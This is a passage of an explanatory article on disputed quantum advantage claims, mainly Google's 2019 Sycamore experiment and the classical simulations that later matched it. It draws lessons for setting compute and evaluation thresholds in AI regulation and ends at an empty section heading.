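# What disputed quantum supremacy claims teach about setting AI capability thresholds in regulation

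## Quantum advantage claims and AI thresholds: the basic ideas

A quantum computer calculates with the states of very small physical systems, such as single atoms or superconducting circuits, that follow the laws of quantum mechanics. Since 2019, several research groups have announced that such a machine did something no ordinary, or "classical", computer could do. Other researchers then looked for better ways to do the same calculations on classical computers, and in several cases they found one. Only some of the announcements have stood so far.

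Lawmakers writing rules for artificial intelligence face a similar problem. They want to place extra duties on the most capable models, so they must set a threshold and a way to tell when a model has crossed it. Nobody can measure a model's capacity for serious harm directly, so rules rely on the amount of computation used in training, a test score, or the judgement of a company or an official. The quantum disputes are a well-documented record of experts declaring that a threshold had been crossed and then arguing about it. Any lessons for AI rules have to be inferred, because the two fields differ in what they measure and in the consequences of a mistake.

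### What a quantum computer does

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a blend of the two, and a group of qubits can be in a blend of every possible string of 0s and 1s with one digit per qubit. Two qubits have four such strings, three have eight, and N have 2^N. A complete description of the group assigns each string x a complex number ψ(x), called an amplitude. Measuring the qubits returns a single string, and the probability of getting x is the squared magnitude of its amplitude, |ψ(x)|².

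Suppose three qubits are in a state where 000 and 111 each have amplitude 1/√2 and the other six strings have amplitude zero. Measuring the qubits gives 000 half the time and 111 half the time, so the three bits always match. Describing each qubit separately can't capture this correlation, which physicists call entanglement.

A program for such a machine, called a circuit, is a sequence of gates. Each gate acts on one or two qubits and changes the amplitudes by a fixed rule. For example, the controlled-NOT gate flips one qubit if another is 1. *Who can compete with quantum computers?*, a set of lecture notes by Waintal, Huang and Groth (2026), explains that the whole machine amounts to a device for multiplying an enormous list of numbers by special matrices. But a run on N qubits gives the user only N bits, not the 2^N amplitudes, so learning more requires another run.

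Real gates also make errors. Some come from decoherence, the leaking of quantum information into the surroundings, and others from more ordinary causes, such as a control pulse that lasts slightly too long. Waintal and colleagues put the error rate of the best current hardware at around one in a thousand per gate. Errors accumulate over a circuit and reduce its fidelity, which is the overlap between the state the machine should have produced and the state it did produce, with 1 for a perfect match. If ε is the average error per gate and n is the number of gates, fidelity falls roughly as e^(−εn). At one error in a thousand, fidelity is about 37 per cent after 1,000 gates and less than 1 per cent after 5,000. Error correction is meant to solve this by encoding one reliable qubit in several unreliable ones, but the 2019 machine and its early successors did not use it.

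### Why exact simulation runs out of memory

The most direct way to simulate a quantum computer is to store every amplitude and update the list gate by gate. At standard precision, an amplitude takes 16 bytes, eight for each of the two real numbers in a complex number. N qubits therefore take 16 × 2^N bytes, and each extra qubit doubles the memory required.

| Qubits | Amplitudes | Memory at 16 bytes each |
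|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 16 kilobytes |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 17 gigabytes |
| 34 | 17 billion | 275 gigabytes |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 18 terabytes |
| 50 | 1.1 quadrillion | 18 petabytes |
| 53 | 9 quadrillion | 144 petabytes |

Computing time grows with memory because a gate generally changes the whole list of amplitudes, even when it acts on one qubit. The program groups the amplitudes into pairs and multiplies each pair by a 2 × 2 matrix. On a large machine, the two amplitudes in a pair may be stored on different processors, and a single gate then requires sending half the list back and forth over the network.

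The record simulation shows how severely memory limits this method. *Universal Quantum Computer Simulation of 50 Qubits on Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer* (De Raedt, Kraus and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full simulation of 50 qubits, on the JUPITER machine at Jülich in Germany. Two of JUPITER's roughly 24,000 processor units would be enough to hold 34 qubits. Holding 50 required eight times the memory the team could use, so they compressed each amplitude into 2 bytes, which somewhat reduced precision and increased running time. Each added qubit doubles the memory needed, so this eightfold saving was worth three qubits. For 53 qubits, the number in the Google processor behind the 2019 claim, even the compressed list would need eight times the available memory.

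Physicists have used classical machines to compute many quantum states of well over 50 qubits, some of them to the full precision of the computer. Waintal and colleagues therefore call the view that such states are out of classical reach popular but naive. Instead of storing the full list of amplitudes, the physicists used tensor networks, which encode the same numbers in many small tables. A program multiplies tables to recover the amplitudes it wants. In the simplest kind of network, the tables form a chain, one per qubit, and their size depends on how much entanglement there is across each link. Qubits without entanglement need only tiny tables, however many qubits there are. Entangling gates make the tables grow (a controlled-NOT can double the size of a link), so the computation needed for an exact result rises exponentially with the circuit's depth, the number of successive layers of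 gates, but only in proportion to the number of qubits. A program can also reduce the computation by discarding the least important entries and accepting a small, controlled error.

Noise can also make classical simulation easier, because the simulation only has to match the quantum machine's actual, flawed output. The number of qubits alone therefore doesn't determine how hard a machine is to simulate. Circuit depth, qubit layout, entanglement and error rate also matter, as does the ingenuity of the people writing the simulation.

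### Quantum advantage and how claims fail

The physicist John Preskill introduced the term "quantum supremacy" in a 2011 talk, published as *Quantum computing and the entanglement frontier* (Preskill, 2012), to describe a future era when controlled quantum systems would perform tasks beyond the reach of ordinary digital computers. Preskill (2019), in *Why I Called It 'Quantum Supremacy'*, explained that the term covered such tasks whether or not they were useful. Most researchers now prefer "quantum advantage", which here means that a quantum computer performs a defined task, useful or not, faster than any existing classical computer can. Some authors reserve the term for useful computations, and LaRose (2024), in *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage*, found no standard definition for any of the competing terms.

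A stricter test comes from the theorist Dominik Hangleiter. Hangleiter (2026), in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, lists three criteria:

- The device must solve a computational task specified beforehand, which means that it takes an input and that its operators program it accordingly.
- As the task gets larger, the ratio of classical running time to quantum running time must grow, ideally exponentially.
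- No classical machine available at the time can solve the task that the device actually solved.

The requirement that the task be programmed excludes experiments on arbitrary physical systems. Many materials behave in ways that nobody can compute exactly, but that does not make them computers. The growing gap is a mathematical claim, and it is less certain than it sounds. Preskill called the difficulty of simulating highly entangled systems "widely believed but unproven", and allowed that there might be clever classical methods that nobody had yet found. LaRose notes that many of the experiments have no rigorous proof of hardness, and that the claims rest on the best algorithms known at the time of publication.

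The comparison with existing machines can therefore change in two ways. Classical hardware can improve, which ends an advantage that was real when it was announced. Or someone can find an algorithm that the old hardware could have run, which means the advantage never existed.

The quantum computer's own output can also be hard to check. When a quantum computer factors a large number, anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors. The tasks in most advantage experiments have no such check, because confirming the output takes the same sort of calculation that is supposed to be out of reach for classical computers. Teams therefore test smaller or simpler circuits and extrapolate, or they compute a related quantity that is easier to obtain. Hangleiter describes the resulting claims as based on "a proxy of a proxy of the quantum fidelity", but defends the practice as ordinary experimental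 science. In Hangleiter's informal poll of colleagues, fewer than half believed that anyone had achieved quantum advantage.

LaRose uses three terms, in increasing order of strength, for work that undermines a quantum advantage claim. A challenge significantly cuts the time a classical simulation would take. A weak refutation gives evidence that classical computers expected reasonably soon could do the simulation. A refutation, which LaRose also calls a strong refutation, is a classical simulation that runs faster than the quantum computer did. LaRose's table lists eleven claims made between October 2019 and March 2024. At the time of the review, two had been refuted, four weakly refuted and two challenged, while the other three had faced none of these.

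The grades of refutation are worth distinguishing because they rest on different kinds of evidence. Only a strong refutation requires someone to do the computation. A weak refutation is partly a forecast about hardware. In a sense, so were the original claims, because a team that says a task would take a supercomputer thousands of years can only have estimated that time.

### Why AI rules need a line

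Most AI systems pose no large-scale danger, and duties such as safety testing, incident reporting and securing a model's files against theft cost money. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, points out that a law imposing such duties has to identify the models that warrant the attention. Because ability comes in degrees but a legal duty either applies or does not, someone has to choose a capability threshold, the level of ability at which duties begin, and a trigger, the measurement or decision that puts them into effect.

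The trigger can be an input, usually training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute is a practical measure because developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders such as the companies that rent out chips can help to verify it without seeing the model's design. Compute also rises with cost, so a threshold mostly spares small firms. But the paper calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk, since some high-compute models may be harmless while some models below the threshold may be harmful, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability.

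A test result is a more direct measure of what the rule is meant to address. Evaluators give the model a set of tasks, such as finding flaws in software, and the duties begin above a certain level of success. Heim and Koessler rate such evaluations as a better guide to risk than compute but much harder to carry out. The evaluations also come late, because evaluators can't test a model before it exists. Heim and Koessler propose using compute as a first filter and closer examination to determine which safeguards a model needs.

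The trigger can also be a person's judgement. A developer may conclude from all its evidence that a new model has reached a level named in the company's safety policy, or an official may decide that a model belongs under the stricter rules. In its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) treats designation by the Commission as a separate route and includes a procedure for contesting it. A person can consider evidence that no formula covers, but an outsider cannot check the decision simply by repeating a measurement.

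Compute is used as a proxy because of scaling laws, which relate the resources spent on training to a model's average error in predicting data it has not seen. That error falls fairly smoothly as compute rises, but a model's abilities improve less regularly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes how early versions of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when results jumped well above chance. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing marking, which hides gradual progress. The explanation may not matter much to a regulator if the harm in question also depends on getting something exactly right.

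### Counting training compute

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers by a computer. FLOPs measure the total number of operations, like the distance a car has driven, while a chip's speed is measured in operations per second.

For most language models a short formula gives a fair estimate. During training, each token (a word or piece of a word) goes through the model forwards, to make a prediction, and then a backward pass works out how to adjust the parameters, the numbers that the model learns. The forward pass costs about two operations per parameter and the backward pass about four. Hence

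training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

In one example, the European Commission estimates that training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so the formula needs a correction. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, advises counting only the active parameters. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports that its V4-Pro model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* puts its training data at 33 trillion tokens. With only the active parameters, the formula yields 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for this stage of training, a little under the European threshold. With all of them,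 it would yield 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, more than thirty times as much.

A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved, which is typically between 20 and 60 per cent for language models. Erben and colleagues prefer this method for regulation because it reveals less about a model's design. They also tested the short formula on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and got 3.8 × 10^25, about 6 per cent below the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. The European Commission accepts either method within an error margin of 30 per cent. Applied to V4-Pro's figure, that margin would extend well past 10^25.

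People disagree more about what to count. The EU's rule counts the computation used to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and generating artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, the main initial run, because the scaling laws describe that stage and because fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent when they wrote. But they also cite estimates that changes after pretraining can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, so work that adds little to the count can greatly change what the model does. A year later, Erben and colleagues found the link between pretraining compute and capability weaker than before, partly because newer models do a lot of extra computing while they answer.

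A quantum team compares its machine with the best classical program anyone has written so far. The European rule likewise targets models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, which change from year to year. In both fields, people who announce that a threshold has been crossed have usually measured a proxy for the capability, not the capability itself. What happens when that announcement is based on a proxy and a comparison that can change?

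## Google's 2019 claim and the shrinking 10,000-year estimate

In October 2019, researchers at Google announced that their quantum processor, Sycamore, had done a calculation in 200 seconds that would take the world's fastest supercomputer 10,000 years. They had measured the 200 seconds but extrapolated the 10,000 years. Within five years, other researchers had done the same calculation on ordinary hardware in less time than Sycamore took.

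### The experiment

The task was random circuit sampling. The computer receives a randomly chosen quantum program, called a circuit, and has to return strings of 0s and 1s, each about as often as an ideal quantum computer would. The strings have almost no use. Martinis and Boixo (2019), in *Quantum Supremacy Using a Programmable Superconducting Processor*, compare such a program to the beginner's "hello world" exercise and explain that a random circuit has no structure for a classical program to exploit.

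Sycamore was a grid of 54 superconducting qubits, each linked to its nearest neighbours. The experiment used 53 of them. Each layer of the circuit applied a randomly chosen single-qubit gate to every qubit, then two-qubit gates to neighbouring pairs in a fixed pattern. After 20 layers, the machine measured all the qubits and produced a string of 53 bits. It did this a million times in 200 seconds.

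Very few of those runs were free of errors. The circuit had 1,113 single-qubit gates and 430 two-qubit gates, with average error rates of 0.16 and 0.62 per cent, and reading out each qubit failed about 4 per cent of the time. Multiplying the corresponding success rates gives a roughly 0.14 per cent chance that nothing fails. Google estimated the fidelity at about 0.2 per cent, so the output resembled one good string in every 500, with the rest random. The team got that figure from the cross-entropy score, which tests whether the output favours strings that the ideal circuit makes likely, and had to extrapolate it from circuits that were easier to simulate.

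### Where the 10,000 years came from

Since no supercomputer had enough working memory to store all 2^53 amplitudes, Google's team used a method that needs much less memory but much more time. *Supplementary information for "Quantum supremacy using a programmable superconducting processor"* (2019) calls it the Schrödinger-Feynman algorithm.

The method divides the chip into two halves of 26 or 27 qubits, each small enough for a modest machine to simulate on its own. Some gates link the halves, but any two-qubit gate equals a sum of at most four terms, each of which acts on the two qubits separately. Picking one term for every linking gate makes the halves independent. The program simulates both halves, combines the results, and repeats this for every other choice of terms. Each set of choices is called a path, and adding up the results from all the paths gives the exact answer.

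In the 20-layer circuit, 35 gates crossed the line. Of these, 31 had four terms and 4 had two, which makes 4^31 × 2^4, or about 7 × 10^19, paths. The team grouped the paths into 4^30 jobs and ran the first 1,000 on small rented cloud machines, where a job took 246 seconds on average. They multiplied that time by the number of jobs, then by 0.002 because the simulation only had to match a fidelity of 0.2 per cent, and got 1.6 × 10^14 core-hours. A million processor cores would need between 10,000 and 20,000 years for that, and the team's table gives 10,000. At Google's cloud prices, the computation would have cost 3.1 trillion dollars.

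The same table shows how steeply the estimated classical runtime rose with circuit depth, with almost all of the increase in the last few layers: two hours for 12 layers, two weeks for 14, four years for 16, 175 years for 18 and 10,000 years for 20.

Google's team never ran the hardest circuit on Summit, the Oak Ridge supercomputer usually cited with the 10,000-year estimate. On Summit they ran a different program from the one behind the estimate. It sampled the 12-layer circuit in 1.29 hours and completed a tiny part of the 14-layer one. They judged it impractical from 16 layers on because each of Summit's nodes had limited memory. They also mentioned a shortcut that could have made the main method 16 times faster, but left it out of the estimate. They still called their figures a lower bound, reasoning that so many jobs running in parallel would slow each other down. That was probably true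 for the program they had timed, but Pan, Chen and Zhang (2021) pointed out in *Solving the Sampling Problem of the Sycamore Quantum Circuits* that the time one algorithm takes doesn't limit what other algorithms can do.

### IBM's reply

A draft of Google's paper appeared by accident on a NASA server in September. IBM, which had its own 53-qubit processor, responded on 21 October, two days before *Nature* published the final version. In *Leveraging Secondary Storage to Simulate Deep 54-qubit Sycamore Circuits*, Pednault, Gunnels and colleagues (2019) estimated that Summit could do the calculation in about two and a half days.

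They proposed keeping the full list of amplitudes on Summit's disks. At eight bytes each, 2^53 amplitudes take 64 pebibytes (about 72 petabytes), and Summit had 250 pebibytes of disk. Because disks are far slower than working memory, they would load a large slice of the list, apply as many gates as possible, and write it back before loading the next one. With the gates in a suitable order, each slice would move between disk and memory only five times. Disk traffic accounted for 74 per cent of the estimated 2.55 days, communication between processors for 19 per cent, and arithmetic for less than 7 per cent.

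The simulation's output would have been better than Sycamore's, since it would contain every amplitude at high fidelity. Extra layers would also have added relatively little time, with 36 of them taking six and a half days. But a 54-qubit circuit would fill 128 pebibytes, and a 55-qubit one would not fit on Summit.

IBM's *On "quantum supremacy"*, a post for a wider audience, called two and a half days a "conservative, worst-case estimate" and concluded that Google had not reached the threshold. That conclusion depends on IBM's definition of supremacy as doing something classical computers can't do, since Summit could do the calculation by IBM's estimate. If quantum advantage is defined as greater speed, Sycamore would still have had it, because two and a half days is about 1,100 times as long as 200 seconds.

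IBM never ran the simulation, as Pednault and colleagues say plainly. They based their time estimates on published results from another supercomputer and on internal tests. Five years later, LaRose found that nobody else had run it either and called IBM's challenge unsubstantiated. Pan and colleagues thought it unrealistic that anyone could take over all of Summit's memory and disks to run it. IBM's estimate did show, however, that the 10,000-year figure rested on an assumption about memory that was open to question.

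### Contracting a tensor network

Most later attempts used tensor networks. To find the amplitude of one output string, a program goes through these steps:

1. It writes each gate as a table of numbers. A two-qubit gate has two inputs and two outputs, each of which can be 0 or 1, so its table has 16 entries.
2. It links the tables. Where a qubit leaves one gate and enters another, the output of the first table and the input of the second become a single shared index.
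3. It fixes the ends. Every qubit starts at 0, and the final outputs take the digits of the chosen string.
4. It merges two linked tables into one, by multiplying the entries that agree on the shared index and adding up the results for 0 and for 1. This is called contraction. The program repeats it until a single number remains, which is the amplitude.

Merging the tables in any order gives the same answer, but some orders take far more computation than others. The same is true of ordinary table multiplication. Multiplying a row of 1,000 numbers by one 1,000-by-1,000 table and then by a second takes two million multiplications, but multiplying the two large tables together first takes a billion. In a circuit, a half-merged table with k loose indices has 2^k entries, so one with 28 loose indices fills about two gigabytes. Finding the best order is intractable for large networks, so programs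 search for a good one.

When the tables still grow too large, the program can slice the network. It fixes one shared index at 0 and contracts everything else, repeats this with the index at 1, and adds the two results. Slicing ten indices gives 1,024 smaller contractions. This usually increases the total work, but each contraction fits in a single chip's memory and runs independently, so thousands of chips can work at once.

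Noise in the quantum machine further reduces the computation needed to imitate it. A machine with a fidelity of 0.2 per cent behaves roughly as if it returned a correct sample once in 500 tries and a random string otherwise. To imitate a million of its strings, a classical program can compute 2,000 correct samples and mix in 998,000 random strings. Alternatively, it can contract only 0.2 per cent of the slices, because each slice in these circuits contributes about equally to the fidelity. With either method, the computation required is proportional to the fidelity the program has to match.

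For Sycamore, this saving was 500-fold, and Google's 10,000-year estimate already included it. Without it, the estimate would have been five million years. But a 500-fold saving offsets only about nine doublings of the computing time, which can double many times as a circuit gets wider and deeper. Hangleiter argues that this is why the later experiments remain extremely hard to imitate, even though their scores are also well below 1 per cent. In Hangleiter's view, a general method that did better than this proportional saving would be major progress.

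### From months to seconds

In February 2020, Johnnie Gray and Stefanos Kourtis addressed the merging order with a program that divides the network into clusters with few links between them, works out an order within each cluster, and searches through many such divisions. *Quantum Advantage* (2026), a review of tensor-network methods, credits them with a speedup of about 10,000 over Google's figure. They estimated that Summit would need 195 days, assuming it ran at 68 per cent of its peak speed. This was much longer than IBM's two and a half days, but the calculation didn't require all of Summit's disk storage.

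The difficulty of simulating Google's circuits depended heavily on its choice of gate. LaRose describes another attempt that month, in which a team simulated 54-qubit, 20-layer random circuits at about Sycamore's fidelity in under 48 hours on a single processor core. But these circuits used a common two-qubit gate that splits into two terms. Google had picked one that splits into four terms of nearly equal size, and the team's method could not reach the required fidelity with a four-term gate.

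*Classical Simulation of Quantum Supremacy Circuits* (2020), from a team at China's Alibaba, cut the estimate to under 20 days on a cluster comparable to Summit. *A density-matrix renormalization group algorithm for simulating quantum circuits* (2022) cites a time of 833 seconds for one perfect sample, and at that rate 2,000 samples would take 19.3 days. For the 14-layer circuit, LaRose reports that the Alibaba team collected three million samples in 264 seconds, less than half Sycamore's time. Google had estimated that this classical simulation would take 1.1 years. The Alibaba team suspected that there might never be "an unequivocal first demonstration" of quantum supremacy, only a period in which the hardware kept improving.

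Until then, every classical running time for the full 20-layer circuit was an estimate. *Simulating the Sycamore quantum supremacy circuits* (Pan and Zhang, 2021) reported the first strings produced from it on classical hardware. The computation took about five days on 60 graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. The program left 21 of the 53 outputs unfixed, so a single contraction gave the amplitudes of two million strings. Their cross-entropy score was 0.739, hundreds of times higher than Sycamore's, but all the strings shared the same 32 digits. A quantum computer returns unrelated strings, and repeating the contraction for each one would have taken far too long.

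The same objection applied to the first simulation time measured in seconds. *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (2021) reported a 304-second simulation on a new Chinese Sunway supercomputer with about 42 million cores. LaRose describes the output as a single string, while other later writers describe it as a million or more correlated strings. The difference may matter little, since the task requires a million unrelated strings. A second Sunway paper, *Redefining the Quantum Supremacy Baseline With a New Generation Sunway Supercomputer* (2021), puts the time for the real task at under a week. According to LaRose, the machine took 276 seconds to produce one independent string, and at that rate 2,000 would take 6.4 days.

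In November 2021, Pan, Chen and Zhang solved the full problem. They chose about a million groups of 64 strings at random, computed the amplitudes for all the groups in a single sliced contraction, and drew one string from each group. To make the contraction feasible, they deleted four of the circuit's 430 two-qubit gates. This cut eight links, each cut halving the fidelity, which left 1/256, or 0.39 per cent. Google's choice of gate also allowed a further shortcut. When slicing fixes one of the gate's inputs, the gate reduces to two terms of very unequal size, and the smaller can be dropped with little loss of fidelity. After 21 such shortcuts, the fidelity was still about 0.37 per cent, nearly twice Sycamore's.

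Pan and colleagues split the work into 65,536 pieces of 427 seconds each and completed them on 512 GPUs in 15 hours, about 270 times slower than Sycamore. They published the samples and the code, and LaRose notes that another group reached a similar time two months later. Pan and colleagues also predicted that a supercomputer performing 10^18 operations a second could finish in a few dozen seconds if it ran at high efficiency, though their own GPUs had reached only 19 per cent of peak speed. Because of that prediction, LaRose classes the result as a weak refutation.

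The first classical run to beat Sycamore came in 2024, when Zhao, Zhong and colleagues, in *Leapfrogging Sycamore*, produced three million strings in 86.4 seconds on 1,432 GPUs. Sycamore had needed 600 seconds for the same number. They pooled the memory of eight GPUs at a time, which cut the number of slices the network needed from 2^30 to 2^24 and alone made the calculation about 11 times faster. They then contracted only 0.03 per cent of the slices.

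That small fraction would normally give far too low a cross-entropy score. Zhao and colleagues raised the score to Sycamore's 0.002 by computing about a thousand candidates for every string they needed and keeping the most likely one. This selection did not raise the fidelity, which was only about 0.018 per cent, so anyone who thought the task was to match the quantum state, and not just the score, could fairly have objected.

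The objection did not last long. *Achieving Energetic Superiority Through System-Level Quantum Circuit Simulation* (2024), posted the following month, reports a 14.22-second run at a fidelity of 0.002 on a system of up to 2,304 GPUs. The run used 2.39 kilowatt-hours of electricity, compared with 4.3 for Sycamore, so the quantum machine no longer had an energy advantage either.

| Date | Approach | Hardware | Time | Run or estimated | Output |
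|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2019 | Chip cut in two, paths summed | 1 million cores | 10,000 years | Estimated | Strings at 0.2% fidelity |
| Oct 2019 | Full list kept on disk | Summit | 2.5 days | Estimated | Every amplitude |
| Feb 2020 | Better merging order | Summit | 195 days | Estimated | Strings at 0.2% fidelity |
| May 2020 | Better order and slicing | Cluster like Summit | Under 20 days | Estimated | Strings at 0.2% fidelity |
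| Mar 2021 | One large batch | 60 GPUs | 5 days | Run | Correlated strings |
| Oct 2021 | Batch on a supercomputer | Sunway | 304 seconds | Run | Correlated strings |
| Nov 2021 | One independent string at a time | Sunway | Under a week | Estimated | Strings at 0.2% fidelity |
| Nov 2021 | Four gates removed | 512 GPUs | 15 hours | Run | 1 million strings at 0.37% fidelity |
| June 2024 | Few slices, likeliest strings kept | 1,432 GPUs | 86 seconds | Run | 3 million strings with a score of 0.002 |
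| July 2024 | Larger pooled memory | Up to 2,304 GPUs | 14 seconds | Run | Strings at 0.2% fidelity |

*Quantum Technologies* (2026) warns that several of these calculations had different objectives, and the times do not form a single falling curve. The estimate rose from days to months between the second and third rows because the method changed. Neither IBM's nor Sunway's calculation had produced a million independent strings, but a reader who knew only the headline numbers could have believed in 2019 that the matter was settled in IBM's favour, or in October 2021 that Sunway had nearly caught up.

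### Google's forecast and the larger machines

Google's team had expected the 10,000-year estimate to shrink. Brooks Foxen, a team member, told Signal Integrity Journal in 2019 that better classical hardware and algorithms would probably reduce it, but he was comfortable with the claim because Sycamore was then 1.5 billion times faster. The team also expected larger quantum processors to outpace improvements in simulation. eeNews Europe reported a prediction that quantum computing power would grow at a "double exponential" rate, with the exponent itself growing exponentially.

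Foxen's margin of 1.5 billion disappeared in under five years. The forecast about larger processors has proved more accurate. In 2021, the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) ran the same kind of experiment with 56 qubits and 20 layers, then 60 qubits and 24 layers. Google followed in 2023 with 67 qubits and 32 layers, and 70 qubits and 24 layers. USTC has since reached 83 qubits. Quantinuum, which builds trapped-ion processors, used 56 qubits and more recently 98, with an error rate of about 0.15 per cent per two-qubit gate, a quarter of Sycamore's. Its machines can also link any two qubits, so entanglement spreads quickly and there is no convenient place to cut the circuit when simulating it.

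Hangleiter, writing in December 2026, finds that the 2019 experiment is still the only one of these that anyone has simulated to the required score. Simulating USTC's 56-qubit experiment is within reach and, by one estimate, would take 1.4 × 10^22 operations, or a few days on thousands of GPUs. That is about 500 times as many as Pan and colleagues needed for Sycamore's 53 qubits, though the two counts come from different programs. Hangleiter knows of no method that comes close to simulating the larger experiments, despite considerable effort.

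After seven years, the largest of these experiments has fewer than twice as many qubits as Sycamore, which is modest growth for something forecast to be double exponential. Even so, a quantum team that adds qubits and lowers its error rate can undo years of classical progress. Better merging orders, slicing and pooled memory have made tensor-network contraction hundreds of millions of times more efficient than Google's original method, but the computation it requires still grows exponentially with the size of the circuit. A classical algorithm whose computing needs grow more slowly would change that, and nobody has proved that none exists.

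### What the simulations refuted

In 2019 Google said that the world's best supercomputer would need 10,000 years for the task, and that classical computers could not reasonably carry out this particular computation, with 53 qubits, 20 layers and a fidelity of 0.2 per cent. Both statements have turned out to be wrong. In 2024 a classical cluster did the computation faster than Google's quantum processor.

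The time estimate was wrong even for the hardware of 2019. Pan and colleagues counted about 2.8 × 10^19 operations for their simulation. The processor speeds in IBM's reply imply that Summit could perform at most about 3.8 × 10^17 operations a second at the same precision. At the 19 per cent efficiency that Pan's GPUs reached, Summit would have finished in six or seven minutes. This rough calculation ignores the difficulty of fitting the program into Summit's memory, but it suggests that Google's figure was too high by a factor of several hundred million, and that nearly all of the error came from the program. The 2024 methods needed even fewer operations, so Summit might have beaten Sycamore if those methods had been known in 2019.

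Whether Sycamore ever had an advantage therefore depends partly on what counts as one. In October 2019 it was faster than any classical computer running any program that existed, but the classical computers of the time could probably have matched or beaten it with better programs.

The broader milestone, a programmable quantum computer outperforming every classical one on a defined task, no longer depends on Sycamore. Hangleiter holds that the later experiments have achieved it, and found that many colleagues who disagreed had dismissed the whole line of work after the 2019 circuit was simulated classically, apparently without following what came next. Faster simulation also leaves Sycamore's physics result intact. Martinis and Boixo note that earlier experiments had tested quantum mechanics in systems with about 1,000 possible states, while Sycamore's circuits had about ten quadrillion and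 the error rates still matched the predictions.

Later classical simulations can even strengthen the evidence for Google's experimental result. In 2019, Google could only estimate Sycamore's performance on the hard circuits by extrapolation. By late 2021, the second Sunway team could check those estimates directly, computing the scores for circuits of up to 14 layers in minutes. LaRose credits Google's release of its exact circuits and all of its samples with speeding up later work.

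## Sampling scores and the classical programs that match them

Most of the classical programs that caught up with Sycamore simulated its circuit. Other researchers looked for ways to get a high cross-entropy score, Google's main evidence that the machine had done the task, without simulating the full circuit. On some circuits, their scores have come within about a factor of ten of the quantum machines' scores. Supremacy claims for quantum machines that use light fared worse, and by 2024 classical simulation had weakened every major claim made up to then.

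### What the score measures

To calculate the score, a team takes the strings that its machine returned, works out how likely an ideal quantum computer would be to return each one, and averages those probabilities. For n qubits,

score = 2^n × (average ideal probability of the returned strings) − 1.

A string picked at random has an average ideal probability of 1/2^n, so random guessing scores zero.

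Take a circuit with two qubits, for which an ideal machine would return 00 with probability 0.5, 01 with probability 0.3, 10 with probability 0.15 and 11 with probability 0.05. An honest sampler returns each string exactly that often. The average ideal probability of its output is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.365, and its score is 4 × 0.365 − 1 = 0.46. Other programs can do better or worse:

| Program | How often it prints 00, 01, 10, 11 | Average ideal probability | Score |
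|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesser | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Gets the first digit's odds right, guesses the second | 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Honest sampler | 0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.365 | 0.46 |
| Always prints 0 first, guesses the second | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Always prints the likeliest string | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The task is to return each string about as often as an ideal machine would. The program that always prints 00 fails completely, yet it scores more than twice as much as the correct sampler. The same thing happens with large circuits. A perfect machine scores about 1 on a typical random circuit, but Barak, Chou and Gao (2020), in *Spoofing Linear Cross-Entropy Benchmarking in Shallow Quantum Circuits*, point out that printing only the likeliest string would score higher, by a margin that grows with the number of qubits. For 53 qubits,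 that score would be roughly 36. A million copies of one string would be easy to notice, but a program can spread its output over many likely strings and still score too well.

Physicists adopted the score because it works for a noisy machine that really does run the circuit. If the two-qubit machine returns a proper sample one time in ten and a random string otherwise, it scores 0.046, a tenth of the 0.46 it would score if every string were a proper sample. On a large random circuit, where a perfect machine scores 1, a machine like this would score 0.1, which is also its approximate fidelity. The score also needs relatively few strings, whereas comparing the full distribution of outputs with the ideal one would take exponentially many. Its statistical error is about one divided by the square root of the number of strings. A million strings would therefore give an error of about 0.001, which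 is half of Sycamore's score, so the teams collected many millions.

### Scores that nobody could compute

The ideal probabilities have to come from a classical simulation, which is supposed to be infeasible for the hardest circuits. Every team therefore had to estimate its score on those circuits.

One method is to run a series of smaller circuits, compute their scores, and extend the trend to larger ones. Another keeps the circuit at full size but makes it easier to simulate. LaRose says Google's team removed some or all of the two-qubit gates across a line dividing the chip, which left two halves that a classical computer could handle more or less separately. Quantinuum's team also ran its circuits forwards and then backwards, and counted how often the qubits returned to their starting state. This estimates fidelity without simulating the circuit classically.

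Hangleiter calls this chain a proxy of a proxy, because the easy circuits stand in for the hard one and the score stands in for fidelity. Hangleiter trusts the first link because the different routes gave consistent answers, and it would take a strange coincidence for all of them to go wrong together just as the circuits became too hard to check. Researchers have since tested this link directly by using better simulation methods to compute Sycamore's 2019 score, which agreed with Google's estimate within the margin of error.

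A noisier quantum machine is easier to imitate, because the computation needed falls in proportion to the machine's fidelity. Noise doesn't make the score easier to check, since that always requires the exact output probabilities of an ideal, noise-free machine. Hangleiter notes that noisy experiments are therefore often easier to simulate than to verify.

### Scoring well without simulating

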